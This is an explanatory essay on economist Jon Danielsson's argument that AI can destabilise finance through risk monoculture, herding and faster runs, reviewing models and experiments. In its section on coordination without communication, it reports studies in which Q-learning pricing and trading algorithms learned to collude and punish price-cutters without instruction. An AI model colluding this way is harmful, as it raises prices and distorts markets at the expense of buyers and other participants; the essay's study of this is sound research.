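# Jon Danielsson on artificial intelligence, procyclicality and systemic risk

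## What is Danielsson's theory of financial risk, and how did it lead him to AI?

Jon Danielsson is an economist at the London School of Economics, where he directs the Systemic Risk Centre, which studies how financial systems fail. For more than two decades he has argued that the most dangerous financial risk comes from people reacting to one another, and that standard risk measures mostly miss it. Since 2017 he has applied this argument to artificial intelligence, usually with Robert Macrae, also of the Centre, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada. They argue that AI can make the financial system less stable even when each AI does its own job well.

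Systemic risk is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working. One bank can lose a fortune while payments and lending continue elsewhere. Regulators use microprudential policy to supervise individual firms and their day-to-day risks, and macroprudential policy to try to prevent and contain crises of the whole system. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, stress how different the two jobs are. A microprudential supervisor has a rulebook and sees similar events repeatedly, whereas a macroprudential supervisor guards against crises that strike a typical rich country about one year in 43 and look different each time.

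On his website, Models and Risk, Danielsson calls it a fallacy of composition to believe that keeping each financial institution safe makes the whole system safe. One reason the belief is wrong is procyclicality, meaning behaviour that amplifies the financial cycle, with more lending and buying in booms and more selling and withdrawal in busts. Cutting lending in a downturn is prudent for a single bank, but if all banks do it together, they deepen the downturn.

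### Risk from inside the system

The central distinction in Danielsson's work, between exogenous and endogenous risk, goes back to *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002), a paper he wrote with Hyun Song Shin, who was then also at the LSE. They call a risk exogenous when the shock comes from outside the system, and endogenous when the system itself generates and amplifies the shock. Exogenous risk is like roulette, where the players' bets do not affect where the ball lands, so a long enough record of past spins gives the odds. Endogenous risk is closer to poker, since the outcome depends on what the other players do. Danielsson and Shin think that most risk management treats markets as roulette, and that this does little harm until a crisis, when risk management is most needed.

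Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames. It opened on 10 June 2000 with thousands of people on it, and within moments it was swaying so hard that some of them clung to the rails. It was then closed for more than 18 months. The engineers, Arup, had allowed for the weight of the crowd but not for how people would react to its movement.

In Danielsson and Shin's account, people take about two steps a second, and each step also pushes slightly sideways, alternately left and right, with a force of around 25 newtons. The sideways push therefore completes one cycle per second, the frequency at which the bridge wobbled. Ordinarily, one walker's push to the left cancels another's to the right, and the chance of a thousand independent walkers falling into step is practically nil. But when a gust of wind moves the deck, everyone shifts their stance at the same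 moment to keep their balance. This pushes the deck further, so people have to shift more, and the wobble keeps growing after the gust has died down. Danielsson and Shin conclude that with enough people on the bridge, the probability of their walking in step is close to one.

In Arup's later tests, the bridge's movement increased only slightly as the number of pedestrians rose to 156, then sharply when ten more were added. An inspector who watched the bridge with 100 people on it, and then with 150, would have had little warning.

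Markets meet the same two conditions, because people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Suppose the price of an asset falls. Traders who bought it with borrowed money take losses. They then have to sell, either because their lenders demand more collateral (a margin call) or because they hit loss limits set by their own firms. Their sales push the price down further, which forces more traders to sell. This spiral can continue after its original cause has passed, even though every trader is following sound practice.

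The stock market crash of October 1987 shows how mechanical this can be. Many fund managers were using portfolio insurance, which imitates a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price. If Π is the price of the option and p is the price of the share, the option's delta is Δ = dΠ/dp. It is negative because the right to sell gains value as the share loses it. A trader can copy the option by holding Δ shares (that is, shorting |Δ| shares) and Π − pΔ in cash, and adjusting the position as p changes. The trader must sell more shares as p falls, because Δ becomes more negative, and buy shares as p rises.

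One small trader can do this without affecting anybody. In 1987 about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market's value before the crash, followed formal programmes of this kind. Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October the market fell by about 10%. Under their formulas the portfolio insurers should have sold about $12 billion by then, but they had sold only about $4 billion. They still had $8 billion to sell when trading opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash. The formulas were based on the assumption that the market could absorb the sales, which stopped being true once so many people relied on it.

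Danielsson and Shin accept that the roulette view works well enough when traders hold different opinions and positions. The danger from endogenous risk grows as those opinions and positions become more alike. Before the 1998 crisis at Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted American hedge fund, other funds and the trading desks of large banks had copied its trades. When some of them began to unwind those trades, the rest lost money on the same positions.

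### Calm as a warning sign

If agreement builds up in quiet times, measured risk may be lowest when actual danger is growing. The economist Hyman Minsky said that "stability is destabilising", because people take more risk when the world seems safe. Risk management can have the same effect even if nobody feels bolder. A bank might cap the amount it could lose on a bad day and estimate that amount from recent price swings. If the swings halve, the bank can double its position and stay under the cap.

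Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested the dictum in *Learning from History*. They collected monthly stock prices for 60 countries, in two cases back to 1800, and matched them with a standard list of banking crises, which gave them 3,700 country-years and 259 crises. For each country and year they calculated volatility, the standard deviation of twelve monthly returns after inflation, and estimated its slow-moving trend using only data that existed at the time. They then used a logit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, to see whether a crisis was more likely to begin when volatility had been above or below trend over the previous five years. Their controls included income per head, inflation, changes in public debt and the quality of political institutions.

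Long spells of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not once the controls were included. A 1% fall in volatility below its trend was associated with a 1.01% rise in the probability of a crisis. Both figures are probably percentage points, and if so the effect is large, since the average yearly probability in developed countries runs from about 1% in New Zealand to 6.6% in the United Kingdom. The effect was weaker when averaged over one year (0.64%) or ten (0.84%). That fits the theory reasonably well, because people need time to grow confident, and after a decade the calm has become normal.

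Low volatility is a decent but imprecise warning sign. On a scale where 50% is a coin toss and 100% is perfect foresight, it scored 76% alone. On the smaller sample of an earlier study of credit booms, it scored 80% alone and 85% when combined with credit growth. Danielsson and his co-authors also found the intermediate steps. Unusual amounts of lending followed low volatility in 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, and higher leverage (the ratio of financial firms' assets to their own capital) followed it in 31 countries with data from the 1980s.

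Not all the results support the theory. Danielsson and his co-authors found no relationship between calm and crises before 1914, which they attribute to the small role of stock markets at the time. They also found none in a sample of 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, using either of two lists of crises. They argue that so short a period contains too few crises, and they may well be right, but this means that the finding depends on the long historical record. A regression of this kind also can't prove that calm causes crises, because the cause could be something else that occurs alongside calm.

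### One day in a thousand

Minsky's dictum concerns the build-up to a crisis, and Danielsson has a separate account of what banks want during one. In *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* (2024), a column for the economics site VoxEU, he writes that banks maximise profit on perhaps 999 days in a thousand but care about survival on the remaining day, when some upheaval hits.

He takes the formal version from the economist A. D. Roy, who in 1952 proposed a "safety first" rule for investors. In Danielsson's version, from his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a financial institution maximises profits subject to not going bankrupt. On ordinary days bankruptcy is remote, so the constraint has no visible effect and the bank looks like a plain profit-maximiser, but on the last day only avoiding bankruptcy matters.

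To survive a crisis, a bank needs liquidity, meaning cash or assets it can turn into cash at once. So it stops lending, cancels credit lines and moves what it has into the safest asset available, which today is reserves at the central bank. This hoarding deprives other banks of funding. Danielsson considers the resulting fire sales, runs and refusals to lend the main damage that crises do. He gives the example of August 2007, when investors "went on strike".

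The figure of 999 is illustrative, since a thousand trading days is about four years and systemic crises are much rarer than that. The important point is that institutions switch to a different goal on the last day, so more data from ordinary days does not help much in forecasting it. Danielsson adds that regulators cannot abolish this switch, because it comes from self-preservation.

### What counts as systemic

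Danielsson traces crises that look very different to the same few weaknesses. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) identify these in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* as leverage, liquidity stress and opacity. When prices fall, leveraged firms have to sell. When frightened firms scramble for liquidity, they leave others short of it. Opacity means that nobody can tell who is exposed, so it makes sense to distrust everyone.

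A comparison in the 2022 paper shows that the size of a loss explains little of the harm that follows. The crash of 1987 took about $600 billion off American share prices in a day, with little effect on the real economy. In 2008 the entire market in subprime mortgages, home loans to risky borrowers, was worth less than $1.2 trillion. If half of those borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half of the money, the loss would have been under $300 billion, and Danielsson and colleagues note that actual losses were much smaller. Yet the threat of those losses nearly brought down the financial system, because it exposed links between institutions that nobody had known about. The 1987 crash was a pure case of endogenous risk, but it did not become a systemic crisis. A price spiral seems to need debt and hidden exposures to cause one.

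His view of the boom in AI investment follows from this. In *Of AI bubbles and crashes* (2025), a VoxEU column, Danielsson and Macrae argue that a bubble in a new technology can leave real benefits behind. The 2026 slides give the example of the internet, which remained after Yahoo faded and Google won. They see little reason for policymakers to worry about investors' losses if shares rather than debt financed the bubble, unless those losses reduce the appetite for risk elsewhere. Danielsson's systemic worry about the boom is quite narrow and concerns banks' exposure to opaque AI debt. Losses on debt held by bondholders, insurers, hedge funds or pension funds stay with them, but losses at banks reach credit and payments. If the banks' debt holdings are also obscure, supervisors will struggle to see them building up.

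That distinction may be too simple. Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, and by Danielsson and Shin's own account its losses spread because it had borrowed heavily and others held the same positions. Hedge funds can hold AI debt safely only if they have not bought it with borrowed money.

### The step to AI

An AI that learns from data should be good at measuring exogenous risk, where past observations are plentiful and the goal is clear. Danielsson therefore expects it to do well in banks' internal risk management and in microprudential supervision. It has much less to learn from when risk is endogenous, because the causes stay hidden until a crisis, there have been few crises, and each has been unique in important respects. He is most doubtful about what the 2022 paper calls macro AI, a system in charge of macroprudential policy or of a firm's long-run survival.

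AI may also change the risk it measures. If institutions come to share one view of risk, which Danielsson calls risk monoculture, they are more likely to react in the same way to a shock. His 2017 column on AI ends by forecasting "lower volatility but fatter tails", meaning calmer ordinary days and worse extreme ones. The calm is also a concern, because the volatility study found that banking crises tended to follow years of unusually low volatility.

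The main texts on AI, with dates from the publications themselves and from Models and Risk, are these:

- November 2017: *Artificial intelligence and the stability of markets*, VoxEU column.
- November 2017: *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk*, discussion paper with Macrae and Uthemann.
- 2022: *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, with Macrae and Uthemann, in the *Journal of Banking and Finance*; a working paper from June 2019.
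- 2023, revised 2024: *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, with Uthemann.
- July 2024: *AI financial crises* and *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability*, a pair of columns.
- May 2025: *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence*, policy brief with Uthemann.
- July 2025: *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, with Uthemann, in the *Journal of Financial Stability*.
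- September 2025: *Artificial intelligence, supervision and financial stability*, with Uthemann.
- October 2025: *Of AI bubbles and crashes*, VoxEU column with Macrae.
- August 2026: *Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides to accompany his textbook *Global Financial Systems*.

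## Why would AI make financial institutions act alike?

Danielsson's argument about risk monoculture rests on the premise that AI does its job well. Banks and funds mostly share the goal of earning the highest expected profit their risk limits allow. Their portfolios differ partly because they measure risk differently and optimise imperfectly. In the 2022 paper, Danielsson and colleagues argue that AI erodes both sources of variation.

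When one system measures risk better than its rivals, firms copy or buy it. Competing systems also learn from the same public data, risk models and best practice, so they arrive at similar estimates of each asset's risk. Better optimisation then moves each institution closer to its ideal portfolio, and because those ideals are now similar, the institutions hold similar portfolios. This works well, perhaps for years, so people trust the systems more and take more risk. When an event occurs that none of the systems predicted, they all revise their estimates in the same direction, and their owners sell the same assets at the same time.

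Danielsson and colleagues expect AI to make institutions act alike even if they keep different appetites for risk. They also say that regulation and best practice had been harmonising risk management for decades before AI, so AI speeds up an existing trend. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a similar result from outside finance. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements, because everyone who uses the rule makes the same errors.

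The most doubtful step in the argument is that better measurement leads to similar portfolios. It holds if the systems learn mainly from public information. If AI instead helps each firm exploit its own private data, better measurement could make portfolios differ more.

### An example with bank capital

Capital rules show how a shared estimate becomes shared selling. A bank must fund part of its assets with its own capital, and riskier assets need more of it. If K is the bank's capital, k the required ratio and w the average risk weight on its assets, the most it can hold is

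A = K / (k × w).

A bank with 8 of capital and an 8% capital requirement can hold up to 8 / (0.08 × 0.5) = 200 of assets at a risk weight of 50%. If a shock raises the weight to 80%, the limit falls to 125. A bank that held the full 200 must then sell 75 unless it can find new capital, even though it has not yet lost anything.

If ten such banks share one risk model, they sell a total of 750. If only five use it, and the other five have models that leave the weight at 50%, sales come to 375. The numbers are invented, but sales generally rise with the number of banks using the model. If the sales then push prices down by 1%, each selling bank loses 1.25 on the 125 it kept. Its capital falls to 6.75 and its limit to about 105, so it has to sell another 18.

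The same rule has the opposite effect in a boom. Danielsson and colleagues point out that risk weights follow defaults, which are low in good times, so banks can expand just when everyone else is expanding.

The example also shows that diversity has limits. Having five banks on the other model halves the sales, but those banks can't buy what the rest are selling, because at a 50% weight they already hold their maximum of 200. Different views absorb a shock only if some of the people who hold them have money to spare. And if the danger really has risen, ten accurate models from ten suppliers would all raise the weight.

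### Few suppliers

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, add an argument about market structure. Advanced AI needs computing power, specialists and data, all of which are scarce and expensive. They cite a cost of more than $100 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, and median pay of $901,000 for data and AI specialists at American banks in 2022. Mergers have also left a few large vendors of financial data, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global. For all but the largest firms, renting AI may make more sense than building it. Many firms already rent risk management systems, and a leading example is Aladdin, a platform run by the asset manager BlackRock. A vendor's system probably relies on a single view of how markets behave, so its customers share its blind spots.

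In their 2025 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann describe a market where the biggest banks build their own AI and mid-sized ones buy it off the shelf. This fits awkwardly with the idea of a monoculture, since the banks whose failure would do the most damage are also the most able to differ. They answer that training data overlap even where the systems differ, and that regulation imposes common data requirements on everyone. That is plausible, but it makes the claim that the largest banks will act alike depend more on shared data than on shared vendors.

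The August 2026 slides extend the point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Danielsson accepts that these narrow the gap with the leading companies' products, but argues that they don't remove the concentration, because developers train them on much the same data. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thinks open-weight models and smaller providers may ease some of the concentration. Both views can be right, because a bank that runs a downloaded model can keep using it if the supplier fails or raises its prices, but the model's estimates may still match those of the bank's rivals.

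Nobody seems to have a good measure of this concentration. The FSB reported in October 2025 that limited data make it particularly hard to monitor dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB's June 2026 consultation includes supply-chain concentration among the issues firms should manage.

Most current uses of AI would also not lead institutions to sell together. The FSB found "apparently limited use for critical functions" of generative AI, as quoted in QA Financial's *G20 finance body warns of deepening software risks*. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in a policy note with the same title as the 2022 paper, cite surveys by European regulators showing that banks use AI most often for customer support, money-laundering checks, fraud detection and client profiling, while asset managers use it mainly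 to support human decisions. Sharing a fraud detector gives two banks no reason to sell the same bonds. Cecchetti and colleagues still consider model uniformity a source of systemic risk. They add that institutions may react abruptly when they discover that a model they share is faulty, a possibility that Danielsson's causal chain leaves out.

### Coordination without communication

So far the institutions act alike because they see alike. Danielsson and his co-authors also worry that algorithms could learn to coordinate, and for this they repeatedly cite Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In that study, simulated firms with constant costs sell competing products to buyers who shift gradually towards whichever is cheaper. A Q-learning algorithm sets each firm's price. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each the long-run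 profit from charging price a in situation s, where the situation consists of recent prices. After every round it updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit this round + δ × highest Q in the next situation].

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another to test it.

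Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had instructed them to collude and they could communicate only through prices. If one algorithm cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones. The researchers found the same when they varied the number of firms, made costs or demand unequal, and added uncertainty.

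*Artificial Collusion*, a later reply in *Management Science*, disputes the practical danger. It finds that Q-learning reaches collusion only over timescales too long to matter to a firm, and only when competitors are committed to the same algorithm. The second condition is less reassuring in finance, where Danielsson predicts that institutions will share an algorithm. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) examined the question in financial markets and found that simulated traders using reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, could sustain collusive profits without communicating.

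Collusion is still a poor model of a fire sale. Members of a cartel gain from one another's restraint, but in a fire sale that restraint breaks down, even though each bank would be better off if the others held on. Calvano and colleagues show that algorithms can learn to coordinate without communicating, which removes one reason to think the danger is far-fetched. They don't show that trading algorithms would settle on selling together, and Danielsson and colleagues themselves say that the harm depends on which outcome the algorithms settle on.

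### 1987 and 2007

Danielsson's historical precedents are the portfolio insurers of October 1987 and the quant funds of August 2007. In their 2023 paper, he and Uthemann call trading algorithms "the reason" for the 1987 crash. In his 2026 slides, he writes that portfolio insurance and programme trading "contributed" to it, which is easier to defend. In August 2007, several quant funds, which choose their trades by statistical rules, sold the same holdings at once and drove prices down. His description of this episode has changed in the same way. The 2022 paper attributes it to "AI-based" algorithms, whereas in the slides he refers to funds that were running the same strategies and unwound them together.

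The later wording seems right, because neither episode involved AI in today's sense. Portfolio insurance followed a fixed formula and did not learn. The two cases do support the last stage of Danielsson's argument, that similar strategies produce simultaneous selling even when nobody intends it. They also suggest that this can happen without a complete monoculture, since portfolio insurance covered only a small part of the American market in 1987.

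The events of 1987 and 2007 give less support to the claim that institutions using AI will act more alike than those run by people. Human managers adopted the same formula in 1987 and crowded into the same trades in 2007, which is some evidence against the slides' statement that humans are more heterogeneous and therefore stabilising. The 1987 crash also never became a systemic crisis, despite the joint selling.

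### Do language models follow the herd?

The most direct test comes from two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2026). In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, first released in September 2025, they repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals, this time with language models as the traders instead. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

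The traders deal one at a time in an asset that turns out to be worth 0 or 100. Each sees the price, all earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, the trader states what it would do for each possible signal. A trader that would make the same trade either way is ignoring its private information, and Hansen and Lee count this as herding if the trade follows the majority.

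In the basic version, the models traded on their own signal 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the professionals, and never herded. In a second version, there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed. Informed traders know when it has, but the market maker who sets the price does not, so the price responds too slowly to earlier trades and herding can be profitable. Hansen and Lee ran this version twice, the second time with added guidance on how to make optimal decisions.

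| Share of decisions, second version | Professionals | Models | Models with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
| of which profitable herding | 4.1% | 0% | 47.4% |

The models in the middle column acted independently largely by mistake. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. But it had left out the other traders' purchases. Including them raises the expected value to 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so the best decision was to buy either way.

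Hansen and Lee conclude that AI could reduce herding, but grant that the guided result complicates this. In that result, better optimisation produced more herding, as Danielsson would expect. It seems to matter more for his argument because a trading firm would tune its AI for profit, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than the four tested and may well do the calculation correctly without help. Herding of this kind also has a benefit, however, because it moves prices closer to what traders collectively know.

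The experiment also can't settle the question of monoculture, which Hansen and Lee expressly set aside. In the unguided second version, almost every decision followed one rule, to trade on the private signal. The trades varied because the experimenters gave traders different signals. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a conference discussion of the paper, Liu asks what would count as a private signal in a real market, given that nearly all the information available to AI is public. If traders all follow that rule and receive the same signal, they make the same trade.

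Experiments that simulate whole markets have produced mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models price assets close to their fundamental value, but that their outcomes vary less than people's. The models in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) instead extrapolated recent price trends, as human investors often do, and traded strongly on those extrapolations. Prompts could change this behaviour considerably.

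### Shared errors and separate decisions

Institutions that use different models may still act alike if those models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that they often do. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. This is similar to Danielsson's claim that convergence comes from quality. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

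Some of the figures are weaker evidence than they appear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or bias. The natural comparison would be the correlation between human forecasters' errors.

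For copies of a single model the overlap is plainer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation, ρ, of 0.68 between agents running the same model. The number of independent forecasters to which N such agents are equivalent is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which for ten agents is about 1.4. Adding agents barely helps, since even a thousand would be worth fewer than 1.5. In the study, a market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a related result for losses. When many AI agents depend on one underlying model, part of the risk of extreme harm remains however many agents there are. Their parameters are illustrative, so the result shows that such a floor exists without saying how high it is.

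Institutions that share a model can still make different decisions. When the prediction-market researchers told some agents to bet against the truth, the correlation between those agents' errors and the others' turned negative (−0.33), although all of them ran the same model. No bank would give that instruction, but the result shows how far a prompt can override the effect of sharing a model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 AI agents that build portfolios by different methods. If they all use one language model, its errors could turn the apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". The risk is limited because the agents use fixed mathematical methods that give different answers, and it arises mainly where a language model judges the results.

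Real institutions differ in more ways than these agents do, including in their client data, mandates and risk limits. A pension fund with no debt can hold its assets through a fall in prices that forces a leveraged hedge fund to sell, even if both have the same forecast from the same model. These differences should lead institutions to different decisions on most days. They matter less when a shock pushes many firms against their limits at once, as in the capital example, where the banks have to sell. Hansen and Lee's traders had no lenders, capital requirements or clients asking for their money back, so their experiment can't show how much firms' decisions would still differ under such pressure.

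## Would AI make financial crises faster and more likely?

When a shock hits, a bank or fund can either stay or run, which means selling assets or withdrawing funding to protect itself. Under the survival rule that Danielsson takes from Roy, it should absorb a mild shock, and perhaps buy what others are selling, but get out before everyone else if bankruptcy threatens. His example is Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 and left its banks with large losing positions to sell. Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest to sell and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little.

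An AI that manages a bank's liquidity faces the same choice between running and staying, and Danielsson accepts that it steadies the market whenever it stays. To show that AI makes crises more likely, he therefore has to explain when it would run. He and Uthemann do this with a game-theoretic model in their 2025 paper.

### The run-or-stay game

Many investors choose simultaneously whether to run or stay. Running pays 0. Staying costs c and earns b only if no crisis occurs, where b is larger than c. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, the system's resilience. Each investor who runs makes a crisis more likely, which gives the others more reason to run. This property is called strategic complementarity.

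If every investor knew θ exactly, and it lay between 0 and 1, both a run and no run would be self-fulfilling, because each investor would do what they expected the others to do. Danielsson and Uthemann avoid having two possible outcomes by using a global game, in which each investor sees only a slightly noisy private signal of θ and runs if the signal falls below a cut-off.

To find the threshold, consider an investor whose signal lies exactly on the cut-off. It has no idea how its signal ranks among everyone's, so the share of investors with worse signals, who will run, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that this share stays below the threshold θ* is therefore simply θ*. Staying has an expected payoff of bθ* − c, and since this investor is indifferent, that must equal the 0 it would get from running. So

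θ* = c/b,

and a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below c/b. With c/b = 0.5, a system that could survive withdrawals by 45% of investors still collapses, although all of them would have done better by staying.

### Better information

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI changes this game in three ways, first by giving investors more precise private signals. Precision does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect which systems fail, but it makes investors act more uniformly. For example, if c/b is 0.5, resilience is 0.45 and signal errors are normally distributed, about 69% of investors run when the standard error is 0.1, and practically all of them run when it is 0.01. At a resilience of 0.55, the same gain in precision cuts the share who run from 31% to almost none.

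This is the closest the model comes to Danielsson's claim that AI calms ordinary days and worsens extreme ones, which the 2025 paper repeats in its conclusion. Better signals reduce false alarms above the threshold and make runs below it more complete. But the model has no prices and only one round, so it has no implications for daily volatility. Its crises are also all-or-nothing, so a larger run means a worse crisis only if one adds that assumption.

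The second change concerns public information. If AI systems all read the same data very well, an investor who sees bad news knows that everyone else has seen it too, and the situation moves back towards the one in which everybody knows θ. Several equilibria can then return. With normal errors, the game is sure to have a single equilibrium only if

α ≤ √(2πβ),

where α is the precision of the public signal and β that of the private ones (precision is one divided by the variance).

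More precise private information (a higher β) makes a single equilibrium easier to get, while more precise public information (a higher α) makes it harder. If AI improved both equally, the public signal would have the larger effect, because quadrupling both precisions quadruples the left side but only doubles the right. With several equilibria, the same level of resilience might produce a run on one day and none on another. That does not amount to more crises, since the model does not predict how often runs happen.

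### Faster exit

Only the third mechanism, speed, raises the threshold itself. Let µ be the share of investors that use AI. If they run, they always get out in time, whereas a human's attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the human where staying would have. If everyone tries to run, the largest withdrawal that can actually take place is

W = (1 − µ)p + µ.

An investor on the cut-off still thinks that any share of the others might try to run, but successful withdrawals now range from 0 to W instead of from 0 to 1. The chance that they stay below θ* is θ*/W. Setting b × θ*/W equal to c gives

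θ* = (c/b)[(1 − µ)p + µ].

Danielsson and Uthemann take this result from earlier work by Sákovics and Steiner on coordination games. If c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 when no investors use AI, 0.40 when half do and 0.50 when all do. If resilience were equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, going from no investors using AI to all of them using it would raise the chance of a crisis from 30% to 50%.

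In this model, slow humans protect the system because some of them fail to leave in time. The formula isn't specific to AI, so any technology that speeds up exit would have the same effect. Danielsson's slides mention the transatlantic telegraph, which in 1866 cut the delay in news between the London and New York markets from about ten days to almost nothing. AI raises the threshold most where people are still slow. If p is already 0.95, going from no AI to all AI raises it only from 0.475 to 0.50.

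The formula also assumes that AI investors do not make it harder for others to escape. In the Archegos case, the advantage came from being faster than the other banks, which not every bank could be. If AI investors crowd out humans, p falls as µ rises. Suppose half of investors use AI and p drops from 0.6 to 0.2 as a result. W is then still 0.6 and the threshold is still 0.30, so AI has changed who escapes but not how likely a crisis is.

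Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate any of the parameters from data, so their model gives the direction of an effect but not its size. They also assume speed rather than derive it. Danielsson expects that crises that once took days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours, because software reacts faster than officials. In his account, AI systems respond to news within seconds and withdraw liquidity within minutes or hours, while the policy response takes days or weeks. According to a Systemic Risk Centre article (2025), liquidity may already have shifted substantially by the time supervisors notice an abnormal market move.

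For now, few trading firms seem to have given AI that much freedom. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England reports that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warns that this could change quickly.

### Simulated runs

The closest experimental test comes from Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank (ECB). Fifty investors each hold a share in a mutual fund, and 30 of them can either redeem it at once for 1 or stay. The fund's assets are hard to sell, so it has to give up assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out. If W investors redeem, each one who stays expects

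2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ is now the strength of the economy, between 0 and 1. Below 0.5 it is best to redeem whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 it is best to stay. In between, either outcome can be self-fulfilling.

In one set of simulations, the investors were Q-learning algorithms trained over 500,000 rounds, the same kind of algorithm that learned to collude in the pricing study. In the other, they were 30 instances of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model that writes out its reasoning. Each read a description of the game and chose once.

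| Version | Q-learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fund cannot default | All redeem below θ ≈ 0.56, all stay above | Split in the middle range |
| Fund can default | Mass redemption up to θ ≈ 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Imprecise private signals, no default | More redemptions than theory predicts | Close to theory |

In the default version, θ is the probability that the fund pays anything, and the average return is the same as before. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth about 1.05 on average even if the 29 other active investors all redeem, and 1.6 if none of them do. At first, the Q-learning investors learned to stay. But each default paid them nothing and lowered their estimate of the value of staying, while their estimate for redeeming remained at 1. Once an investor had switched to redeeming, it rarely tried staying again, so its estimate for staying remained too low. At the faster learning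 rates, everyone ended up redeeming. When the fund paid 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average return held constant, the excessive runs above θ = 0.77 disappeared.

Instances of the same language model, given the same instructions, worked out the payoffs correctly but made different predictions about what the others would do. At θ = 0.55, some predicted that the rest would stay and so stayed themselves, while others assumed even odds or the worst case and redeemed. When the instances received slightly different private signals, their predictions converged, because each then predicted that the others would follow a cut-off rule.

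The Q-learning result is a different problem from Danielsson's, because these algorithms did their job badly, while the AI he describes does its job well. The result therefore supports him less than it appears to. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary for the ECB's research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) call it "lose-lose", in contrast to collusion, which benefits the algorithms that take part. A firm that saw its system losing money this way would have a strong reason to retrain it.

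The language models are better evidence on his theory. When they received private signals, they behaved much as a global game predicts. But when 30 copies of one model received identical information, only some redeemed, which is evidence against the idea that copies of a model will make the same decision, at least when the choice is finely balanced. That split may depend on how the game is described, since fewer models redeemed when the researchers described it abstractly, without mentioning a fund. Hansen and Lee similarly found that added guidance turned independent traders into herders. Neither experiment tests the speed mechanism, because no trader could gain by acting faster than the others.

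### The double coincidence

A run needs a trigger, and Danielsson's slides now feature cyber attacks prominently among the possible triggers. The VoxEU column *Cyber risk as systemic risk* (2016), which he wrote with Morgane Fouché and Robert Macrae, argues that almost all cyber risk is a matter for individual firms, and that an attack could cause a systemic crisis only if it coincided with other events that had already undermined confidence in the financial system. He calls this the double coincidence.

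An attack that stops a bank's payments is a costly nuisance on a calm day, but it could have made a crisis much worse on 1 October 2008, after Lehman Brothers had failed, or on 16 March 2020, when investors were scrambling for cash at the start of the pandemic. Banks that do not receive a payment at such a time may conclude that the sender is insolvent when only its computers have failed, and start hoarding liquidity. The people at the firms and the central bank who would normally deal with the incident are already busy with the crisis.

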